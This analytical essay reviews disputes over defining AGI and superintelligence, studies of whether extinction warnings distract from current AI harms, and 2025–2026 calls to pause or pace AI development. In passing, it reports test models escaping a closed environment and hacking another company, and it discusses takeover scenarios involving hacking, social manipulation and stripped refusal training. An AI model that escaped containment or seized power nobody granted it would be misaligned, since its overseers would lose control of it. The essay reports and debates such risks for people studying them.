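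Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024) that the wish to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, grew out of a family of movements that includes transhumanism and longtermism and has roots in eugenics. They believed that talk of safety helps these movements avoid responsibility for the people they harm now. But a warning can be sound whatever its origins and whoever gives it. Their better argument is that nobody can draw up tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas engineers can test a bridge against a stated load. Gebru and Torres concluded that researchers should build systems for defined tasks. Many signatories of the pause letter could agree, since much of what they fear is a machine that cannot be tested.

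Other critics asked whose future is at stake. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes the prominence of existential risks as a preoccupation of wealthy parties in the global North, though it does not dismiss the risks entirely. It cites misinformation that had already done damage in Kenya.

Häggström, who had taught AI ethics but admitted that his "true heart" was with AI safety, replied in 2024. He found that demands for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethicists, though he had expected them from both sides. Gebru and Torres had quoted Hinton's remark that replacement by smarter machines is a more serious threat than bias, but left out its ending, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström called the omission malicious.

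The omission misrepresents Hinton, but the asymmetry Häggström found is weaker evidence, because a camp that already has the attention of presidents and prime ministers has little reason to ask its rivals to be silent.

Häggström then questioned the assumption behind the accusation. If the whole subject of AI's effects on society gets a fixed amount of money and attention, whatever AI safety gains, AI ethics loses. But news about AI safety may lead people to care more about the whole subject, and enough of this interest may spill over for AI ethics to gain as well. He said that evidence was needed to determine which effect is larger.

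Häggström also restated the argument for extinction risk in a way that answers some complaints about definitions. His first premise is that people can build a machine vastly superior to a human in the "cognitive capabilities relevant to the ability to take over the world". Like Bostrom's list of superpowers, this replaces "virtually all domains" with the abilities that matter for the argument. He conceded that intelligence has many dimensions and that it is far from obvious how to weigh them.

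His guesses about why ethicists reject the argument are the weakest part of the essay. He suggested, for instance, that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle with a danger that kills everybody equally. He labelled this speculation, and his opponents could just as easily speculate about why mathematicians are drawn to the idea of the world ending.

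### Looking for the distraction

Two early studies that Häggström cited suggest that attention to AI safety does not distract from AI ethics. Erich Grunewald compared measures of attention to AI ethics before and after the spring of 2023 and found that attention had risen. ChatGPT may explain the rise, since it gave people a reason to think about AI. Daniel Friedrich ran an experiment in which people who had first read about AI safety were more supportive of work on AI ethics.

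The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with opening lines about existential threats, another about immediate harms, and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

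In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. They realised that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment, and about capability, likelihood and impact separately in the third.

Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distracted people from immediate harms, they should also have lowered the ratings of those harms.

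| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after headlines about existential threats | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
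| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Some of that many will look true by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards. Only the fall in perceived impact in May supports the charge. Its p-value is just above 0.05, and the effect disappeared in the larger experiment in June. People in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

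*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and reports that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Extinction is unlikely to have taken over the public's attention if it is the theme least likely to mobilise people. The result is also discouraging for the organisers of the 2023 statements.

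These studies measure what ordinary people feel just after reading something. A respondent can rate every danger nine out of ten, but ministers have limited time and foundations have limited money, so they have to choose between dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same reservation, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether it affects funding, expertise and regulators' agendas. On politics, Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This is only one case, but it is the opposite of what the distraction charge predicts.

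The two kinds of harm may also be harder to separate than either camp assumes. The pause letter's first footnote cites Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which suggests ways present-day systems could worsen existential threats from other sources, even without superintelligence.

Even if some attention does move from biased software to extinction, it may be well spent. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* had told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", which it called fearmongering. Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre for existential risk, answered in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He compared the risk with commercial aviation, where there are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents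 a year, so roughly one flight in ten million goes badly wrong. He thought a risk to the whole species should be lower still. *Nature*'s editors would have needed to be extremely sure to dismiss the danger, and Price saw no sign that they had the expertise.

The obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a horrible enough story. Price replied that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. The best-known figure, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, is a median of 5 per cent among machine learning researchers for outcomes "such as human extinction". The words "such as" make it unclear what else the researchers were counting, but even a small part of 5 per cent is far above one in ten million.

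Price's principle is a good reason to investigate the danger, which takes few resources. It gives less guidance on whether to halt the technology, a decision that depends partly on how existential risk is defined. If only extinction counts, the danger lies mainly in going ahead. If losing humanity's potential counts too, a permanent ban on advanced AI might lead to the contented villages, which would also be a catastrophe. The threshold for worrying about that outcome would have to be just as low.

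## The attempts of 2025 to define AGI and superintelligence

A government that wanted to ban advanced AI would have to state what it was banning. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that people can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the statement, as did Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

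In the same month, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) set out ten groups of abilities that an artificial general intelligence must have, and scored two existing systems on them. Hendrycks directs the centre that had released the one-sentence statement on extinction, and his 32 co-authors included Tegmark, Omohundro, Tallinn and Bengio. Critics had accused several of these people of leaving their terms undefined. The paper defines AGI, but gives superintelligence only a single line, taken from Bostrom's 2014 book.

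Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys in which the median date is 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Many readers would take these for the same event. Either the experts saw a difference that the wording doesn't make clear, or they had no settled opinion about one of the questions.

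### Jobs and levels

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An employer could test this for a single job by giving the same work to a machine and a person and comparing the results. Combining these comparisons across jobs is harder, because "most" could mean most kinds of job, most hours worked or most wages paid. The charter also does not specify whether physical work, such as cooking, nursing and building, counts.

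The standard also changes over time. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and machines now do much of that work better than people did. By the standard of 1800, a fleet of self-driving tractors and harvesters would come fairly close to AGI. Some forecasters avoid this problem by tying the standard to a particular year. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold of automating more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025, based on what machines could do, whether or not firms have adopted them.

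*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) raises two further objections to the charter. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, may have no clear price. The law may also forbid a machine to do a job it is able to do, so counting only the value it has produced would underrate it. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Profit can be measured, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

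Morris and colleagues, who included Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, compared nine existing definitions and proposed their own. They wanted to judge a machine by what it can do, or could do if deployed, regardless of how it works internally. They rated performance against people who have the relevant skill, so a machine's English writing is compared only with that of fluent writers. They classified machines by both performance and generality.

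| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
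| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, a chess program | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. They judged that ChatGPT wrote short essays at that level but performed worse on most other tasks.

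The levels let people disagree about something more specific than whether AGI exists. To settle the disagreement, they would still need an agreed list of tasks. Morris and colleagues left that list to future work and called their own placements approximate. Their table also has only two categories of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many different tasks a system has mastered.

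Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at the first level of AGI, which they called "emerging AGI", but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits them with the view that current systems had not reached "any level of genuine AGI". Even specialists can easily misread the label, because "emerging AGI" could describe a weak AGI or something that is not yet AGI.

The scale also cannot rank machines that outperform everyone, because a percentile measures only the share of people a machine beats. A machine slightly better than the best human at most tasks and one a thousand times better would both be at Level 5. Bostrom's extinction argument requires a machine that can overpower everyone who resists it, and reaching Level 5 does not guarantee that ability.

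### An examination for machines

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To test for this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on another, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls it surprising that AI researchers had argued about general intelligence largely without drawing on this research.

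Each of the ten abilities carries 10 per cent of the total, and a machine with 100 per cent is an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
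| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The memory storage test includes requests such as summarising the end of a novel that the user showed the machine the day before. Both models scored zero on this test and on avoiding invented facts, which counts towards retrieval. GPT-5's only zero in reasoning was on a card-sorting task in which the player must work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

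Aguilera Briones rates this definition highly for testability, and with reason, since someone who doubts a score can repeat the task. Hendrycks and colleagues specified kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers. But it also means that two graders may give different scores. The paper allows for this and leaves readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

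It is less certain that the tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Someone who can multiply six-digit numbers in her head is probably good at other things too, but the same ability in a calculator doesn't suggest that. Psychologists checked their tests on people, and Aguilera Briones notes that this doesn't establish what a machine's score means.

The total is harder to interpret than the separate scores. A third of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing, on which GPT-4 scored zero. A well-educated woman deaf from birth would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, yet nobody doubts that she is generally intelligent. A machine that heard perfectly but could not remember the previous day might get the same total as her.

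Hendrycks and colleagues saw this difficulty. They wrote that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia", and recommended publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also compared a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. That comparison fits badly with adding up the scores, because if the weakest ability set the total, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, although their published totals are thirty points apart.

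### One machine, four verdicts

A hypothetical system proves theorems no mathematician can prove and writes software better than any programmer, but does other desk work about as well as an average professional. Every night it forgets everything that happened that day. In the first version of the example, it cannot keep notes.

| Definition | Verdict | Would a notebook change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
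| OpenAI's charter | Probably not AGI, since many jobs depend on remembering last week | Perhaps, if the work then gets done |
| Morris and colleagues | "Competent AGI" if learning a skill for one day counts as learning it | Probably, if the system can relearn skills from its notes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI, with at most 90% | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Not superintelligence | No |

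The notebook matters because the definitions disagree about whether workarounds count. Morris and colleagues wanted to judge what a system can do regardless of how it does it, much as an employer does not mind whether a bookkeeper remembers an invoice or looks it up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to compensate for a weakness, and do not accept searching a database as a substitute for memory. Their objection is reasonable for work that takes months, though well-educated adults also rely on diaries.

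The system's mathematical ability adds little to its score. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so even a machine that is better than every living mathematician cannot get more. This cap makes sense for a definition of human-level AI, but it means the score does not show how far a machine surpasses people in its strongest areas.

A system that is only average at most tasks is clearly not superintelligent by the Future of Life Institute's definition. If it outperformed everyone at everything except remembering the previous day, the answer would depend on what exceptions "essentially all" allows. "All humans" is also ambiguous, because it could mean each person individually or everyone working together. Bostrom's definition has the same ambiguity.

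We cannot tell from these verdicts whether the system is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids and one that can do all of AI research without human help. A system that programs well but forgets what it has done might be the first kind, and if it could keep notes, it might conceivably be the second. The definition is not meant to measure danger, so a minister would be wrong to feel reassured on hearing that the system was "not AGI".

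Memory matters for some dangers. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form most new memories after brain surgery in 1953, still did well on intelligence tests, but he could not have run a conspiracy. A machine with the same limitation would find it hard to carry out a plan lasting months unless it could leave itself messages.

### Prediction and steering

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence as the work of prediction and steering. Prediction means working out what you will observe before you observe it, and steering means finding actions that lead to an outcome you have chosen. For example, a driver going to the airport predicts that the motorway will be jammed at five o'clock and steers by taking the back road.

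Benthall had already replaced "intelligence" with prediction alone. Adding steering brings the orthogonality thesis into the definition, since two systems that make the same predictions may steer toward different goals. Like Bostrom's definition, this one is purely instrumental.

Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as a machine far better than any human at nearly every task of predicting events or steering them toward a chosen outcome. They give no unit or cut-off because they think the danger comes from what such a machine would do to the world, however the word is defined.

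This defence works for clear cases, but people who ran from fires had seen fires and could point to one if asked what they meant. Because there is no superintelligence to point to, a warning about one depends more on the description.

Borderline cases also matter more for Yudkowsky and Soares because their conclusion is stronger than Bostrom's. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might well destroy us, and a few harmless ones would not refute him. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. That has to be true of every machine their description covers, including one that barely qualifies and is locked in a well-guarded building. They could reply that they mean machines far more capable than that, but then they should indicate roughly how capable. Otherwise readers can't tell which machines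 the book's title refers to.

### The case against the words

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks better definitions will not help. The full title of his journal article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), from Mueller's own Internet Governance Project, summarises an earlier version of the article and presents it as the first systematic evaluation of the logic behind fears of AGI. Müller and Cannon, however, had examined that logic three years before.

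Mueller finds three connected fallacies. He thinks the idea of a machine with general intelligence like ours is fundamentally flawed, and that people project human goals, desires and an urge for self-preservation onto machines. He also rejects the claim that superior calculating intelligence would have the power the scenarios give it.

The complaint about projecting human urges applies to films and some newspapers, but less to Omohundro and Bostrom, who derived self-preservation from planning rather than assuming an instinct for it. General intelligence also need not resemble ours to be dangerous. Mueller's doubt about calculation is more damaging because it applies whichever definition is chosen, since a machine that calculated the perfect plan for seizing a port would still need someone or something to carry it out.

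In "Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues named six traps that researchers can fall into when they pursue AGI. In one, the "illusion of consensus", people wrongly assume that they share a goal because they use the same word. For example, two laboratories may both announce that they are building AGI when one means a machine that earns money and the other means a machine that learns like a child.

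Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing that "the takeoff has started". Bostrom used "takeoff" for the period between a human-level machine and a superintelligence. Altman may have meant this, in which case he was claiming that human-level machines already existed, or he may have meant only that progress had become fast, which few people would dispute.

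*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, a Tech Policy Press article by a co-author of the paper on the six traps, calls AGI a "thought exercise" that distracts from better-defined goals. It cites a poll by the main American association of AI researchers, in which 77 per cent preferred giving priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The poll does not show that the respondents found the concept empty, because somebody who believes that AGI would kill us all would give the same answer.

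This is sensible advice for researchers, because a team that wants to detect tumours can find out whether it has succeeded. The advice is less useful for judging the danger, since people who pursue a badly defined goal can still produce something powerful. The alchemist Hennig Brand was looking for the philosopher's stone when he discovered phosphorus in 1669, and armies later used it in incendiary bombs.

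### The record up to November 2025

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) of the University of Tunis examined the evidence for the argument developed from Good to Bostrom and reported that nobody had observed any of its steps. He said that no system had improved itself in a sustained way without people, and that human researchers had produced every major design advance between 2023 and 2025. He concluded that talk of extinction was mainly an ideological distraction from the growing power of a few companies.

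El Louadi's claim about self-improvement was a fair challenge when he made it. Anthropic later reported that Claude writes most of the company's code, but that is still not a machine improving itself alone. El Louadi also counted sixty years without an intelligence explosion as evidence against one. But for most of those years no machine could write a useful program, so even a firm believer would not have expected an explosion yet.

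His figures are weaker than his challenge. One graph shows AI progressing along a smooth line, with no sudden bend that would indicate self-improvement. He explains that he calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a known formula for how errors fall as computing increases. The formula is smooth, so the line would have been smooth whether or not AI had begun to improve itself.

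Another graph compares rising research spending, from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with shrinking annual gains on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores on the exam cannot exceed 100 per cent, so higher scores leave less room for further gains, however much the models improve.

El Louadi sorts risks into "observable" ones, such as lost jobs, and "speculative" ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. The distinction is useful, but he does not always keep to it. He lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" as a current impact of the observable risks, although that figure is a forecast. The dispute about definitions also affects the sceptics' case. El Louadi calls present models "narrow" without defining the word, whereas Morris and colleagues had classed an earlier generation of the same kind of system as general.

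### Power instead of intelligence

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained that the founding texts on superintelligence use the word "intelligence" imprecisely. They proposed talking instead about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people had twenty thousand years ago, they argued, but are already superintelligent by those people's standards, because better tools and more knowledge let them move rivers and warm the climate.

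The worry is that AI systems will become more capable, that their capabilities will bring them power, and that people will lose control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will keep growing. They want to keep those capabilities from turning into power by limiting what systems may do, monitoring them, and keeping people in charge of important decisions.

Power is easier to observe than intelligence, because an auditor can check whether a system has access to a bank account or may send orders to a factory. The auditor can also examine what connects the calculating machine to the port, which addresses Mueller's doubt about calculation. But permissions cover only the power that people grant, and Bostrom's superpowers include hacking and social manipulation, which a system could use to gain power nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect good security to hold against a very capable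 system, while Yudkowsky and Soares do not. Replacing "intelligence" with "power" makes this disagreement much easier to see but does not settle it.

The physicist Michael Nielsen also prefers to talk about power, and he is far more worried. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the danger of artificial superintelligence, or ASI, lies in the power it confers, whether a rogue machine or a human uses it. He imagines a doomsday cult member asking such a system to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. In this example, the system has no goals of its own and only has to be helpful.

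Nielsen then considers the obvious replies. The makers could train the machine to refuse, but armies and some open-source groups will want machines that don't, and others can remove the training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an existing open model much more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen answers the reply that nobody wants the end of the world by citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to bring about an apocalypse with sarin gas. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and killed dozens of people. Nielsen fears that ASI would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

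This scenario depends on whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity. Bostrom called the idea that one exists the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Nielsen admits that nobody knows of such a recipe and that the arguments rest partly on toy models. He compares them to the early twentieth-century dispute over whether carbon dioxide would warm the planet, in which leading scientists disagreed because they trusted different simple models.

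His version relies much less on the disputed terms. It does not depend on final goals or instrumental convergence, and it would work with a machine that is superhuman only at biology. He still defines ASI, first as a machine that outdoes us in "most domains of human endeavour", and a little later as one that outdoes us at "virtually any cognitive task" and can also act in the physical world. The story of the virus works with either definition. He also uses "existential risk" loosely, to include disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people but leave humanity alive, although he warns readers that he is doing so.

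Nielsen believes that much alignment work makes catastrophe more likely, though he hopes he is wrong. He points to ChatGPT, which developers made polite partly by having people rate its answers and training it to produce the kind they preferred. Researchers worried about safety had helped to invent this method, and it made the product attractive enough to speed up the race towards more powerful systems. To judge his claim, we would have to know how fast the race would have gone without the method, and nobody does. Aligned systems could also help to design vaccines and detect attacks. On what people should do instead, he writes "I wish I knew", but he recommends work that strengthens institutions outside the AI companies.

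Nielsen therefore agrees with Princeton's Narayanan and Kapoor about the word, but disagrees with them about how well institutions will cope with AI. They expect society to adapt to it, as it did to electricity. Nielsen grants that responding to problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions, but he doubts that it will work for one that arrives suddenly and makes mass killing easy.

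### Does a ban need a definition?

The best reason to think the missing definitions matter is that a law has to cover borderline cases, while an argument can rely on clear ones. This is especially relevant now that some of the people issuing warnings want a treaty.

The Future of Life Institute's definition could not serve as a legal threshold on its own. It requires a machine to outperform all humans at essentially everything, which a prosecutor could show only after somebody had built the machine and the ban had already failed.

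The term "AGI" would not be much clearer. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay he later revised, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, argues for closing the gates to AGI and superintelligence. He warns that people define AGI in particularly diverse ways. He distinguishes a weak sense, a general-purpose system that works at an average human level, from a full sense, a system that autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or above. A ban based on the weak sense might take effect years before one based on the full sense.

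*The wicked nature of AGI* (2025) lists the lack of a definitive formulation among the features that make AGI a "wicked" problem, which is planners' term for a problem that resists any final statement or solution. Lawmakers often get around the lack of a definition by measuring something else. Many countries ban driving with more than half a gram of alcohol per litre of blood, so the police do not have to define "drunk". Governments also set poverty lines, although poverty is a standard example of a wicked problem.

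Yudkowsky and Soares do the same with computer chips, suggesting that nobody should be allowed to keep more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. An inspector can count chips without deciding what counts as intelligence. The limit would also restrict harmless projects, such as a hospital that uses nine chips to analyse scans, and it might miss dangerous ones, because better methods can achieve more with the same hardware. This is partly why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to outlaw research into such methods.

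How much these errors matter depends on the threshold's purpose. Aguilera Briones distinguishes a definition that settles whether AGI has arrived from one that triggers protective action early. The second kind can reasonably allow false alarms. People will accept many false alarms that inconvenience hospitals if they think a mistake could kill everyone, but none if they think the danger is imaginary.

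Treaties can work even when a central term is undefined. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty forbids any nuclear explosion but does not define the term. The treaty has never formally entered into force, but nearly every country has stopped testing. The United States has accused Russia of conducting very small experiments that break the ban, which Russia denies. That dispute concerns a borderline case, and nobody has argued that a hydrogen bomb test doesn't count as a nuclear explosion.

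A ban needs a threshold and a reason for setting it at that level, but the threshold does not have to be a definition of superintelligence. Officials can defend the alcohol limit for drivers with crash statistics that show how the risk rises with each drink. Nobody has comparable figures linking the number of chips, or a score on any of the 2025 definitions, to the chance of a catastrophe. The limit of eight chips rests on a judgment about how dangerous a system trained with nine could be, and the critics dispute that judgment.

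It also matters who chooses the definition. Aguilera Briones recommends recording, for every definition, who wrote it, who gains from the verdict and who may change it. OpenAI wrote the definition in its charter, can revise it, and would be subject to any law that adopted it. The Future of Life Institute has no product to sell, but it has campaigned against this technology since 2023. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from psychologists who were not thinking about AI, which makes the list harder to skew toward a desired result, although they chose the weights themselves.

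## The public debate of 2026

In September 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, by which they meant machines that nobody has built. The same month, President Donald Trump made "Super Intelligence" his government's name for AI in general, including software that federal agencies already use. Two months earlier, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had published a warning that did not use the word "superintelligence".

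### From "pause" to "pace"

In January, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 38-page essay on the dangers of AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his complaint that "doomerism" was often "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", though he thought people were "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. He described the danger as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Quartz counted twelve times in the essay. He meant millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel laureates, work at machine speed and coordinate flawlessly.

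A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is easier to picture than "superintelligence", since readers know roughly what a Nobel laureate can do. The image combines two of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, the fast mind and the collective one. But the word "country" suggests a common purpose, and a million copies of a program translating letters for a million customers don't have one. Anyone who uses the image to argue that AI is dangerous has to show separately that the systems would act together.

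The employees' warning, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on 28 July. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a closed environment and hacked another company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The 1,171 employees wrote that the leading companies "could be close to automating AI research", and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence laboratory signed it, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

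The letter's wording helped it attract so many signatures. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and fears extinction himself, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked only for the means to intervene later, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out the existential threats. He would have been more explicit but thought that fewer people would then have signed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, wrote beside his signature that the letter "helps establish common knowledge", which was also an aim of the 2023 extinction statement.

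Leaving out "superintelligence" made the letter clearer and more popular. A company can check whether AI has automated AI research by seeing how much of the work its staff still do. Hawking had proposed much the same threshold in 2015, when he spoke of machines better than people at designing AI.

The term "pace" is also incomplete without a way to measure speed. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI's reply that the acceleration of AI "may be so high" at some point that the world will need to pace it, but the company did not say how high. By early December it had proposed a possible measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this could help people follow progress and pace it.

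Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the next two words of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, which means the prediction is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Perplexity is exact and allows comparison between models tested on the same text. Good and Bostrom offered no such measure for intelligence. But perplexity covers only prediction. Training a base model further, after it has learned from text, can make it much better at breaking into computers without changing the base model's perplexity.

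Amodei took up the word in September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, had attacked technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who could make it safe. These are good reasons not to let Amodei set the limit on the pace of AI, but they have no bearing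 on whether a limit is needed.

### A resignation and several percentages

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, then said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade.

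The word "could" leaves some doubt about whether Hubinger was estimating the chance that AI *will* kill everyone or, less alarmingly, the chance that it will be *able* to. Hoes and Gilardi had rewritten their questionnaire because of a similar confusion.

CBS also interviewed Max Tegmark, whose institute's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether a machine must outperform each person separately or everyone working together. Tegmark asked readers to imagine AIs that are collectively smarter than all 8 billion people together, and said that this "would certainly count". His example doesn't settle whether a machine that only outperforms each person separately would count. Such a machine might arrive many years before one that outperforms everyone combined, and legislators would have to specify which of the two a law against superintelligence forbids. Tegmark had also argued in *Life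 3.0* that nobody can rank minds by a single number. "Smarter than all of humanity" is consistent with this only if the machines are better at every task.

Tegmark told CBS that the new development was that "we're getting so close to being outsmarted". Geoffrey Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, and has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a November podcast on which the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil compared their expectations.

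| Who | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI "could kill all humans" within a decade |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity |
| Tegmark | "Way above 50%" | People lose control within a few decades, if an unrestrained race produces billions of superintelligent robots |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% | An intelligence explosion leads to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 |
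| Erdil | About 20% | The same |

Only Kokotajlo and Erdil were estimating the same thing. Someone could agree with both Tegmark and Hubinger, because the race may not happen and losing control would not necessarily kill everyone. Tegmark's figure is the most dramatic of the five, but it is not especially bold, because many people would expect worse odds in a world with billions of superintelligent robots.

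In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) objected to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on how developers train and test their models and on how societies govern them. This is a fair complaint about a percentage given without conditions. A driver's chance of an accident tonight depends on whether he has been drinking, so a passenger can't decide whether to get into the car from the average figure alone. Tegmark, however, did state the condition on which his estimate depended.

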